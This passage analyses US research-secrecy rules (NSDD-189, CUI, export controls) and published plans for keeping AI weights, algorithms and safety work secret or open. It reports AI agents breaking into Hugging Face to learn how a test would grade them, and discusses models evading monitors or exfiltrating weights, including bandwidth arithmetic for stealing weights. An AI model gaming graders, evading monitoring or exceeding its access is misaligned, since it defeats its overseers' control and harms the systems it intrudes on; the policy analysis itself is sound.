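The phrase "ordinarily are published" is hard to apply to AI because university groups publish most of what they learn about training models, while companies often keep their best methods to themselves. If "ordinarily" refers to the whole field, an official could argue that research on training very large models is no longer fundamental, since the companies that do most of it rarely publish. If it refers to the kind of institution, the same experiment could be fundamental at a university and proprietary at a company. The directive contrasts fundamental with proprietary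 research, so the institutional reading seems better. That reading also keeps universities from losing protection just because companies become more secretive.

A university can lose the protection for fundamental research by agreeing to restrictions on the work. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) states that research does not qualify if its results carry restrictions on publication or on access by foreigners. The guide attributes this rule to NSDD-189, which has no such sentence, but the export regulations do exclude work on which researchers have accepted restrictions. If a company lends a university an unreleased model on condition that the company can veto any paper, the project may no longer be fundamental research, even if a federal grant pays for all of it.

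Agencies could exploit the same rule by attaching restrictions to a grant and then arguing that the work was never fundamental. The 2008 memorandum guards against this in defence-funded work by directing programme managers to decide before inviting bids whether they expect the work to be fundamental, and to write any publication limits into the contract.

### Four AI projects under Corson's criteria

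Corson's panel wrote its criteria for universities, with the Soviet Union in mind. Applying them to other institutions, with China as the rival, is an analogy. The criteria are still useful because NSDD-189 has no test of its own for when national security requires control.

For example, a university group might have an NSF grant to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. The group plans to publish, so the work is fundamental research. The field is moving quickly and an interpretability method might help someone build a better model, but it is hard to argue that a paper would give China a significant military advantage in the near term. Researchers outside the United States also do similar work, so under the panel's criteria, the government should not restrict the project. If an agency later gave the group access to a classified model,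 it could protect what they learned about that model without restricting the rest of their research.

A national laboratory's training run is harder to judge because it produces both knowledge and a product. The laboratory might compare several ways of training a model on scientific data, then use the best one to build a system that its staff will rely on. The comparison looks like research that scientists ordinarily publish. The weights look more like a product of development or production, so the directive may not cover them. If the model can help design weapons, its weights could meet all four of Corson's criteria, since a thief could use them at once and nobody else has that file. The training method would not meet all four if laboratories in China already used something similar. If the model had learned from secret nuclear weapons data, the Atomic Energy Act would apply regardless of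 the directive.

A company's unpublished training method may meet the criteria better than any university research. The field is developing fast, the method is a production technique with civilian and military uses, and the company may be the only one that has it. If the method would also soon give China's armed forces a significant advantage, all four criteria favor control. But the company paid for the work and never meant to publish it, so the work is outside NSDD-189, and the government probably can't classify it either. The directive mentions this problem only briefly, warning that growing partnerships between government, universities and industry might make leaks more serious. Donovan proposes that the government offer companies contracts that pay for better security in return for enforceable obligations, though he admits that some companies would refuse.

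The status of a safety team inside a government AI project depends largely on how the project is set up. Safety researchers elsewhere often publish, so a general method for noticing when a model deceives its users could count as fundamental research. It would probably not provide the near-term military advantage required by Corson's test, and the United States would be unlikely to remain its only source. By contrast, a working technique for stripping the safeguards from the project's own model could have an immediate military use, and the United States might be the only country that has it.

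The team would also lack one of the directive's main protections. Agencies have to consider classification before awarding a grant, contract or cooperative agreement, but government employees do research without any of these. The project's leaders could copy the rule by deciding, before each study begins, which results the team may publish. Otherwise a researcher could spend a year on a method she believes is open, and an official could then classify it when she submits the paper.

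### Whether a later president has to follow it

A later president can withdraw Reagan's NSDD-189 as easily as the classification order. In June 2026, Trump rescinded a 1990 presidential directive and a 2022 memorandum in one sentence of the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026).

Agencies are supposed to follow NSDD-189 until a president withdraws or replaces it, but it provides no procedure for a researcher who thinks an agency has ignored it. If a president withdrew it, universities would still have some protection under the terms of their existing grants and the export regulations. Obama's executive order on classification would still protect basic research, but applied research, which includes much of AI, would lose more.

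A president could start a secret AI project without repealing NSDD-189, because the directive does not limit how much research agencies may classify, provided that they follow the normal procedures and consider classification before making awards. It would mainly stop agencies from recruiting universities for open research and then restricting that unclassified work in ways no statute allowed. Congress could make this rule harder to remove by enacting it, but it could also add exceptions, as it has already done for defence research with foreign partners.

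## Controlling work that is not classified

Under NSDD-189, an agency that worries about a piece of fundamental research should either classify it or leave it unrestricted. Yet the government restricts a lot of unclassified research through export law, clauses in research contracts and rules for handling sensitive government information. One restriction can trigger another, so a university group that signs a clause restricting publication may need an export licence to work with some of its students.

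### Controlled unclassified information

Until 2010, agencies used their own labels for sensitive information that they did not classify. There were more than 100, including "sensitive but unclassified" and "for official use only", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*. President Obama's Executive Order 13556 replaced them with a single category, controlled unclassified information (CUI). eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) sets out the detailed rules in 32 CFR part 2002.

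An agency may mark information as CUI only if it fits a category in a public registry that ISOO maintains. Each category needs a specific basis in law or policy, and an agency head's general power to make decisions or assess risks is not enough. An official who thinks a paper on training methods is dangerous therefore can't mark it as CUI for that reason alone. The categories most likely to apply to an AI project cover export-controlled information, technical information with military uses, weaknesses in computer systems, and companies' proprietary information.

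People don't need a clearance to read controlled unclassified information (CUI). An agency can normally share it with anyone whose access furthers a lawful government purpose, which is a looser test than need-to-know. If an agency asked a professor to check a safety case marked as CUI, she could read it in her own office, provided the office had adequate locks and computer security.

The rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI) cover information that a company or university creates or holds for the government. They don't cover what it produces for itself and keeps on its own systems, so a private laboratory's training notes fall outside both CUI and classification.

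Marking information as CUI is much easier than classifying it, because the person doing it does not have to be an original classification authority or describe any damage to national security. Marking information that doesn't qualify counts as misuse, and each agency must have a process for handling challenges, but the regulation gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A document can remain CUI after an agency has given it to a member of the public under the Freedom of Information Act, because the controls don't end until the agency releases it through its official process.

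### Security rules for contractors

Contractors who hold CUI on their own computers generally have to follow NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It covers things like who can log in and what records the system keeps of their activity. Defence contracts have required it since 2017, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). These contracts still use the second revision, which has 110 requirements.

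The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors comply. Contractors began assessing themselves in November 2025, and many would have needed an outside assessor from November 2026. In July the department suspended that second phase, according to its *About CMMC*. Contractors with CUI must still assess themselves every three years and affirm each year that they meet the standard, and a false statement can lead to a fraud case.

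The department blamed the suspension on high costs and a shortage of assessors, which were driving small firms away from defence work. It then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, including complaints that officials marked CUI inconsistently, as reported in SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

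Contractors for civilian agencies may soon face similar requirements. A rule proposed in June 2026 would make them follow the newer third revision of the standard and report breaches within 72 hours. In *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026), an industry source admits that many contractors don't know exactly what CUI is. To address this, the proposed rule would have the agency list the CUI in each contract on a standard form. Procurement lawyers told Starks in October that the final rule could arrive as soon as the end of the year.

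The proposed rule excludes fundamental research from its definition of CUI, apparently in every academic field, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *EDUCAUSE Encourages Continued Improvement of FAR CUI Requirements*. EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education, had asked for this exclusion along with AAU and other university groups. They had argued that security rules for CUI make no sense for research meant for public release, but they accepted an exception when the government supplies CUI for researchers to use. For example, if an agency gave a university a list of unrepaired software flaws for testing a model, the university would have to protect the list but could openly publish a general paper on the testing method.

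Universities also complain that officials put CUI requirements into contracts that involve no CUI. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE asked the Defense Department to train its contracting officers better and said that documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. EDUCAUSE represents the institutions that pay these costs, so it has an interest in making these claims, but the defence contractors' complaints about marking are consistent with them.

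### What the export rules leave open

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with civilian uses, including many that also have military ones. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data behind them. Under both, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States counts as exporting it to the colleague's country, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status. Whether the export requires a licence depends on the technology and the country.

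Section 734.8 of the EAR excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and are intended to be published by the researchers. Its definition of fundamental research resembles the one in NSDD-189 but adds that the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion does not depend on federal funding, so it also covers AI research that a company funds itself and plans to publish. A neighbouring section excludes information that is already public, such as a paper or model weights that anyone can download. Encryption software has separate rules.

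The exclusion applies to the results of the research, so controlled software that a company lends a university for a project stays controlled. Researchers can also lose the exclusion for part of their own work. If a group trains a model, publishes a paper about it and decides to keep the weights private, the weights are subject to the export rules but the paper is not.

The ITAR exclusion is narrower. It covers fundamental research at accredited universities in the United States, so a company or a national laboratory developing military AI can't rely on it. A university loses the exclusion if it accepts restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and imposes specific controls on who may see the results.

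In the late 1990s, Congress moved all satellites, including scientific ones, under the ITAR. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001) complained that the State Department treated only the resulting public data as fundamental research, so a foreign student might need a licence to work with the hardware. To apply for one, the university first had to register as a supplier of defence equipment or services, which COGR saw as conceding that the work was not fundamental. Some researchers stopped speaking at conferences abroad. COGR was lobbying for its members, but the State Department's interpretation was indeed narrower than NSDD-189, which protects the conduct of research as well as its results.

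### When a sponsor must approve the paper

A standard Defense Department clause has long barred contractors from releasing unclassified information about a contract without written approval. It exempts projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. If the officer never makes that determination, or a company automatically passes the clause on to a university, the researchers need permission to publish.

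Once researchers accept that condition, they are not free to publish, so their results no longer count as intended for publication under the EAR. The results become subject to export controls, even though the work is no more dangerous than before, and the university has to work out whether any of its foreign researchers need a licence to see them. If the results are controlled and the university produced them for the government, they may also qualify as CUI, in which case the 110 security requirements would apply.

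Some sponsor reviews do not void the fundamental research exclusion. A sponsor may read a draft to protect a patent, if this delays publication only briefly, or to check that the draft does not reveal confidential information the sponsor provided. A general right to approve the conclusions goes further than either. Stony Brook University's *How is Fundamental Research Defined?* is more cautious and warns researchers that any prepublication review may void the exclusion, even if they agreed to it only verbally. The results can qualify again once every restriction has ended.

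The EAR treats government scientists more favourably than university researchers. Staff at a federal agency or a federally funded research centre can go through their institution's own publication review without losing the fundamental research exclusion. A government AI project could therefore review all its employees' papers and still count them as fundamental research, but the same review might make a university partner lose the exclusion. The project would do better to give the university only work that needs no review.

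Such restrictions became more common after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (Aftergood, 2008) reports that concern about the restrictions led to the Department of Defense memorandum that restated NSDD-189. In the memorandum, the department also told managers to keep monitoring research in case its character changed, since a project that begins with theory may end up building a product.

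### Exporting model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US export control specifically on model weights, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries, with exceptions for close allies. The control applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but not to weights that anyone could download or to closed models less capable than the best open one.

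A company could therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer but not to post them online for everyone. This difference sounds perverse, though a rule against publication would have raised First Amendment problems. The fixed computing threshold was another weakness, because developers can build equally dangerous models below it if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a model needs.

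Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. That left private weights under the general export rules. A company can send most of them to most countries without a licence, but it may need one if the recipient is on a government blacklist or if the company knows the model will help build weapons of mass destruction or serve certain military intelligence agencies. In a government project, officials could classify the weights instead.

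China proposed broader controls in October 2026. Its draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but would not cover foreigners' use of them through a website or app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, much as it is under the American rules.

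The American and Chinese systems seem to differ over whether a first release needs permission. An American researcher can usually put an unclassified method online without asking anyone, and publication takes it outside the EAR. China's draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a laboratory releasing a listed technology for the first time might still need permission. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

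### Whether there should be a middle tier

American export controls fit within NSDD-189's exception for statutes, because Congress passed the laws behind them. CUI is harder to reconcile with the directive, because a CUI category can be based on a regulation or a government-wide policy, and the directive's exception mentions only statutes. An agency that used a category with no statute behind it to restrict a university's fundamental research would violate the directive. The proposed contracting rule avoids this by excluding such research, and the Defense Department reaffirmed its commitment to NSDD-189 in 2025, according to COGR.

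Supporters of a middle tier can argue that without one, an official with a report on an unrepaired flaw in a model's safeguards would have to publish it, leave it unprotected or classify it. Classification would shut out most foreign researchers and anyone without a clearance, possibly including the engineers who could repair the flaw. CUI lets the agency share the report with those engineers and drop the controls after the repair. Some information, such as the medical records in a training set, also needs protection for reasons unrelated to national security.

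The main argument against a middle tier is that it is too easy to use. Officials only have to find a category that fits, and they often will, even for work they might have judged harmless to disclose if they had to describe the damage. CUI has no general expiry date, and contractors who are unsure whether something is CUI have good reason to protect it anyway. Agencies can add tougher measures for critical programmes, but the ordinary standard offers little protection against a foreign intelligence service that wants a set of model weights. The controls can therefore slow American researchers without stopping the most capable thieves.

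The middle tier, controlled unclassified information (CUI), makes the most sense for facts that will soon stop being sensitive and for records that wouldn't normally be published in a journal. It makes much less sense for research methods. A method dangerous enough to keep from a rival state needs stronger protection than CUI offers, and restricting any other method mostly deprives other scientists of it.

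### The bird flu papers

In 2011, the US government tried to find an option between classifying two papers on H5N1 bird flu and letting them be published openly. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered it until it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic strain. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

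The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed the manuscripts. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced this recommendation in December 2011. Officials would find a way to give the full papers to people who needed them, such as scientists watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers while officials worked on the plan.

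The officials first had to decide who qualified to receive the withheld details. Laboratories in countries such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam had some of the strongest claims because the virus was circulating there, but every new recipient made a leak more likely. Export law also made sharing harder, because details that the authors agreed to withhold would no longer count as published or intended for publication, so sending them to a foreign laboratory might require a licence. If a federal agency kept the details itself, someone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Reviewers already had copies, and Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta that September.

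The World Health Organization gathered 22 participants, most of them flu specialists, in Geneva in February 2012. They concluded that nobody could set up a workable system of restricted access quickly enough, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board met again in March to consider revised versions. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air did not die. The board also heard that knowing the mutations could help with monitoring the virus. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

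The Dutch government had also insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised manuscript to *Science*, and he applied under protest. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeals court annulled the ruling two years later without settling whether such a paper needs a licence.

Partial publication might still work in other cases. Here, officials had to invent a system in a few weeks, for research that was already finished and that many people had seen. An AI project could choose its trusted recipients in advance and let them test a model without giving them a copy. But it would still face the export problem, because whatever it withheld from a paper would lack the protection that publication gives.

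In March 2012, the US government adopted a policy requiring agencies to look for such risks in certain proposed or ongoing research on dangerous pathogens. If an agency could not reduce the risks enough, it could ask the authors to remove details voluntarily, classify the work in line with NSDD-189, or stop paying for it.

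## Dividing an AI project into secret and public parts

An AI project can decide how to divide its work before it begins, which the officials who handled the bird flu papers could not do. Several people have published plans for this, and nearly all the plans would keep the model weights secret. The plans differ on whether to keep the algorithms secret too, and on how much of the safety work outsiders should see.

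### Four regimes in AI 2040

The most detailed plan for openness accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the proposals include forcing AI companies to be more transparent.

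Such an agreement works only if each country can check what the other is doing. The AI 2040 transparency plan therefore requires that both governments can verify how the other uses its computing power without having to trust it. It also requires that the weights are safe from foreign intelligence services and that the public can still use the best models, because the authors think people learn more from using a model than from reading its test results. They compare four regimes:

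- Under total research transparency, companies make nearly all their code, experiments and training runs public straight away. The weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive information stay in the data centre.
- Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site that also contains the computers, and American and Chinese auditors inspect the work there. Redacted reports can leave the site, researchers can go home, and the weights can go to the data centres that serve customers.
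- Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors have to stay on the site and can't send information out. Only the weights leave, again for the data centres that serve customers.
- Under a shutdown, governments ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power, so there are no new algorithms to protect. The scenario includes about six months of this in 2029.

Algorithmic security is so strict because a researcher who goes home can remember an algorithm, and because someone could hide fragments of the weights in an innocent-looking report. This strictness also means that nobody outside the project can judge whether it is safe, so both governments would have to rely on the auditors they had confined inside it.

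The paper recommends total research transparency. It argues that if the evidence stays secret, officials must get technical advice from the companies they are trying to regulate. It also expects publication to change which methods companies look for. For example, a company might research models that reason in a form people can't read because it fears a rival will do so first. If every rival could see the method at once, the company would gain no lasting advantage from making its models harder to monitor.

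These arguments depend heavily on the agreement with China. If both governments are limiting the pace of research, each can tolerate the loss from letting the other see its algorithms. A US project trying to stay ahead of China would lose much more by publishing them.

### Three databases and a speed limit

Even under total research transparency, the data centre has to keep some secrets, which it stores in an internal database that nobody can view directly. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR staff member, notes that this rule also applies to the company's own researchers, who can run experiments on a model but can't open the file that contains it.

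A second internal database holds everything else, and researchers on the site can read it. The third database is public and records whatever enters or leaves the data centre. For instance, a member of the public could have an AI search the second database and write a short report on methods for catching deceptive models, which would then be available to everybody. Anyone could also buy computing time in the data centre to test a model that the company was still training.

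The plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second, and users bid for that capacity at auction. A one-megabyte report, which could be as long as a thick novel, takes one second to send, while a two-terabyte file of model weights would take about 23 days even if a thief bought all the capacity. A thief who used only 1% of it to avoid attention would need more than six years. The thief would also have to disguise the weights, because a copy of everything that leaves goes into the public database.

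The cap is less safe than these figures imply. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes would shrink the file to a quarter of its size, often with little loss of the model's ability, and a thief could then finish copying it in about six days. The weights also have to reach the data centres that serve customers, and the plan allows a much faster connection for that, so a spy would do better to attack this connection or the computers at the other end. Under the plan, those data centres would run only approved models and release only verified answers, but they would need as much protection from intruders as the data centre that trained the model.

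### How much would leak

The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. They call these estimates very rough, say they aren't security experts and invite experts to make better ones.

Even under total transparency, some progress wouldn't leak quickly, because it comes from better datasets, which are too large to copy out quickly. Filtered transparency leaks so much mainly because researchers take ideas home in their heads. If the estimates are about right, filtered transparency is a bad tradeoff, because the project gives up open scrutiny and still leaks almost half of its ideas. But the percentages don't show how quickly ideas would leak or which ones would. Delaying leaks by two years could be very useful, and one important leak could do more harm than many small ones.

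METR's recent work gives some idea of what filtered transparency would be like. To prepare its Frontier Risk Report on leading AI companies, METR could only send them questions that were obviously connected to the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, METR could not make even a basic request like "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence, and when others joined in, they raised many points that the group had not considered. Government auditors might have stronger powers, but they could still fail to ask about a problem that nobody had thought of.

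The AI 2040 plan acknowledges that its preferred regime would help secret projects. Its main answer is to improve models mostly through extra computing power, so that there are fewer new algorithms to steal. A secret project would have little computing power by comparison. In one branch of the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, when some 200 million exist in total. This answer doesn't help a project that depends on better algorithms for its lead.

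They also admit that total transparency could discourage honest safety research. A company that can't hide embarrassing results may avoid the tests that would produce them and do research that only looks like safety work. They expect the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan, since it would help their rivals catch up. Another drawback is that a government that changed its mind could stop publishing new algorithms but could not take back those already published.

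### Other places to draw the line

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for protecting both model weights and algorithms. He thinks the algorithms need strong protection years before the weights do, because laboratories are already inventing the methods that future models will use. He would have researchers work in secure government-style facilities, with security clearances, constant monitoring and strict limits on what each person knows. He accepts that this would slow research, but thinks a country that works at 90% speed and keeps its discoveries is better off than one whose rivals steal everything.

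*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion after interviews with more than 100 specialists. It reports that experts can pass on some algorithmic secrets in a ten-minute conversation, saving the recipient billions of dollars and months of experiments. Harris and Harris, who work at Gladstone AI, want to require security clearances for everyone on the project and build new facilities far from cities, where eavesdropping is harder. Many of their sources are anonymous, so readers can't check the most alarming claims.

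The amount of secrecy could also depend on how dangerous the model is. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes three tiers. Low-risk models would be largely unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to test them for safety and be open about their work, but the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, a new classification system would treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. A task force would assign each model to a tier based on factors such as how well it plans and acts on its own. Arnold proposes this despite having written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. His proposal has the advantage of leaving most AI research alone, but a method developed on a low-risk model might later make a high-risk one possible.

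Another approach is to divide the project by team. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that the people who develop ways to verify international agreements work outside the core project, with less strict clearances. Their work reveals little about the models, and they could collaborate with other countries. Inside the project, a civilian board of technical experts would have the same access as on-site contractors and would vote on safety cases before each stage of a model's development. Inspectors could publish redacted reports. The paper does not specify which research results the project should publish.

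Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued earlier for openness in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He fears that secrecy would leave a few dozen people to judge whether an extremely powerful model was safe, and that the same people could use it to seize power. He would keep the weights away from terrorists but publish what the newest models can do, along with an up-to-date safety case. He would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers use the models under heavy monitoring, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

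The table compares what each proposal would keep secret.

| Proposal | Weights | Algorithms and code | Safety findings | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040, total transparency | Secret, even from staff | Public | Public | Anyone |
| AI 2040, filtered transparency | Secret | Kept on site, though staff can remember them | Redacted reports | American and Chinese auditors |
| AI 2040, algorithmic security | Secret | Secret | Almost nothing leaves | Auditors who have to stay on site |
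| Aschenbrenner | Secret | Secret | No specific rule | The NSA or a similar agency tests security |
| Harris and Harris | Secret | Secret | No specific rule | Auditing organisations and universities work with the project |
| Arnold, intermediate risk | Secret | New algorithms secret | Developers must test models and be transparent | No specific rule |
| Arnold, high risk | Secret | Secret | No specific rule | Government audits data centres |
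| Hastings-Woodhouse | Protected from theft | No specific rule | Safety cases go to the board | Inspectors publish redacted reports |
| Kokotajlo | Secret | No specific rule | Public | At least 10,000 monitored researchers |

Much of the disagreement comes from different responses to Chinese spying. Harris and Harris think everyone should assume that China already knows the American laboratories' algorithmic secrets, and they want better security so that it doesn't learn the next ones. Kokotajlo expects China to find out what is happening anyway, so he thinks secrecy would mainly keep the American public from knowing. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated while most of Congress knew nothing about it. The comparison supports publishing a safety case more than publishing code, because a spy who knows that a project exists may still lack the details needed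 to copy it.

### Whether to classify the weights

A narrow rule would classify only the weights and the security measures, leaving the project free to publish its safety research and evaluations. The project would have to decide separately whether to classify its algorithms. RAND's work on security supports treating algorithms and weights differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an organisation might reasonably choose the second-highest of five security levels for its weights and a much lower one for its algorithmic insights.

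One argument for classifying the weights is that they are large and few people need to handle them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on securing weights, as saying that most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the best model. The strictest rules would therefore affect only small groups. The weights' size helps protect them only if the project also limits how much data can leave.

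Stolen weights are also dangerous because the thief can use them at once. Harris and Harris point out that the theft would wipe out the developer's lead in basic training, and could put the thief ahead if it had made other discoveries of its own. A country with more chips could still run more copies of the model than the thief, or let each copy work longer on a problem.

The danger of stolen weights depends on what the model can do. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 would not help China much without the recipe. He worried far more about a future model that could do AI research, because China could use it to build better models. An official who classifies a model's weights should therefore describe the harm that particular model could do. Classifying all weights would cover thousands of small experimental models that pose no threat.

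Withholding a model's weights takes little away from most scientific papers. A researcher who reads about a new way to detect deception needs the method, the tests and the results, and can't learn much by looking at the weights themselves. Withholding the weights does prevent other scientists from repeating the experiment on the same model. They can try the method on an open model, but it might work there and fail on the more capable one.

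This matters most for outside safety researchers. Those studying interpretability, for example, may need to record a model's activations or alter part of it, which an ordinary chat service doesn't allow. The project could let such researchers run experiments on its computers and take away only the results, as in the AI 2040 plan. It would have to check those results, because a person with enough recorded activations could work out some of the weights. A few researchers might still need clearances, and some of the best candidates would be unable or unwilling to get them.

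Controlled access is also safer than giving outsiders copies of a model. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an outside evaluator holding the weights of a secret model would be an obvious target.

Classifying a model's weights does less good if a comparable open model exists, because an adversary can download that one. In that case, an official would struggle to describe any damage from disclosure, and the government should release the weights or at least stop treating them as classified. But the comparison has to cover the abilities that made the model dangerous. An open model might write and translate as well as the government's model but be much worse at breaking into computer networks. The government's weights might also contain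 traces of secret training data that no open model was trained on. The project could check for new open models every few months, so that the weights don't remain classified out of habit.

If the public can use a model, a rival can copy some of its abilities by training a smaller model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model this way, according to AI Frontiers. Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Nevo knows of no reliable defence. Still, a partial copy is usually less useful than the original, and the project can limit how many questions each user asks. If even a partial copy of a model would do serious harm, the project has to restrict who can use the model as well as who can copy its file.

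### Whether to classify the security measures

The case for classifying a site's security measures is strongest for details that help an intruder and are of little use to anyone else, such as guard schedules, network maps and lists of unrepaired flaws. Harris and Harris warn that freedom of information requests could expose details of a data centre. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information from release. Classification would not remove building plans a company had already filed with a city, so the project would have to think about secrecy before applying for permits.

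Secrecy can also let security flaws go unfixed. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together could have let someone reach and copy some of the company's most valuable models. He said staff had reported the flaws to managers, who left them unaddressed for months. His account is anonymous, and the report includes no response to it from OpenAI. But the account illustrates how managers can ignore a weakness when customers, legislators and the public don't know about it.

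Computer security experts have long distrusted systems that are safe only if nobody knows how they work. Cryptographers design codes to remain secure even if an enemy knows everything except the key. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes how security researchers gradually developed norms for balancing openness against its side effects, despite pressure from industry. Researchers commonly report a flaw privately, give the owner time to repair it, and then publish.

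A government project could follow the same practice. It could publish the general design of its defences, classify the details of a particular site, and let cleared outside testers try to break in. It could then announce how many serious flaws they found and how long repairs took, without identifying any that remained. This would give outsiders some evidence of how good the security was, though they would have to trust the testers. Obama's classification order already bars officials from hiding a flaw just because it is embarrassing.

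Harris and Harris redacted parts of their own report and randomised the length of the redactions so that readers can't guess the missing words from the size of the gap. Readers can still learn that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a multibillion-dollar site for six months, and that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Those figures give legislators a reason to demand the fix without revealing how to carry out the attack.

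The term "security measures" creates a problem because some of these measures protect the project from its own models. Suppose a system monitors everything a model does and alerts staff if the model tries to copy its weights to another computer. The system is a defence against theft, but the method behind it is also safety research. Harris and Harris argue that security and control of AI can't be separated. If the project treated every such method as a security measure, much of the research that the narrow rule was supposed to keep open would become secret.

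The project could publish how the monitoring method works and how often it fails in tests on other models, and classify only the settings used at a particular site. Classifying the settings would not always be enough. A method that fails once someone knows how it works may need to stay secret until there is a better one, and a future model might learn to evade a monitor by training on papers about it. The project could keep those papers out of its own training data. Before classifying a method, it should have to explain why the method is too fragile to publish.

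An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggests that outsiders can examine a security failure without making every detail public. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that three investigators, two from METR and one contracted by it, spent six days on OpenAI's premises without pay. They published an account of more than 90 pages and concluded that the break-in was part of a larger effort by the agents to work out how a test would grade them. OpenAI had the right to redact the account. The investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, but readers cannot check this.

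## Weighing what secrecy costs the science

Nobody can list the studies that secrecy prevented, so researchers have to estimate its harm to science indirectly. The best evidence is one careful statistical study and a handful of well-documented cases, and the cases are less one-sided than critics of secrecy tend to suggest.

### How open science finds errors

Suppose a university group publishes a method for telling when an AI model is deceiving its users. The paper has to give enough detail for strangers to repeat the work. A statistician who reads it might notice that the test set is too small, and someone who has used the same data might know that many of the labels are wrong. Other groups try the method on their own models, and some can't get it to work. Researchers with a competing method have a motive to look for faults. If they publish an objection, the authors have to answer it or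 lose credibility, and anyone who joins the field ten years later can read both sides.

The number of readers matters a great deal when an error is hard to see. If each reader independently has a probability p of spotting it, the chance that at least one of n readers will is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p at 2%, 30 readers have a 45% chance of catching the error and 300 have a 99.8% chance. Real readers are never fully independent. People who trained together and work for the same boss tend to miss the same things, so 30 colleagues may do worse than the formula predicts.

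Secrecy interferes with every part of this process. The need-to-know rule makes readers fewer and less varied, and those allowed to see the method may not be allowed to see the data. Nobody outside the project can repeat the experiment. Competitors with a motive to object either have no access or work for the same director as the authors. An objection may end up in a classified memo that the next team doesn't know exists.

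Publication gives people a chance to find errors, but many papers get few careful readers, and a false result can survive in the open literature for decades. Secrecy therefore prevents only the checking that a result would have received if published, which may be very little for a routine result.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

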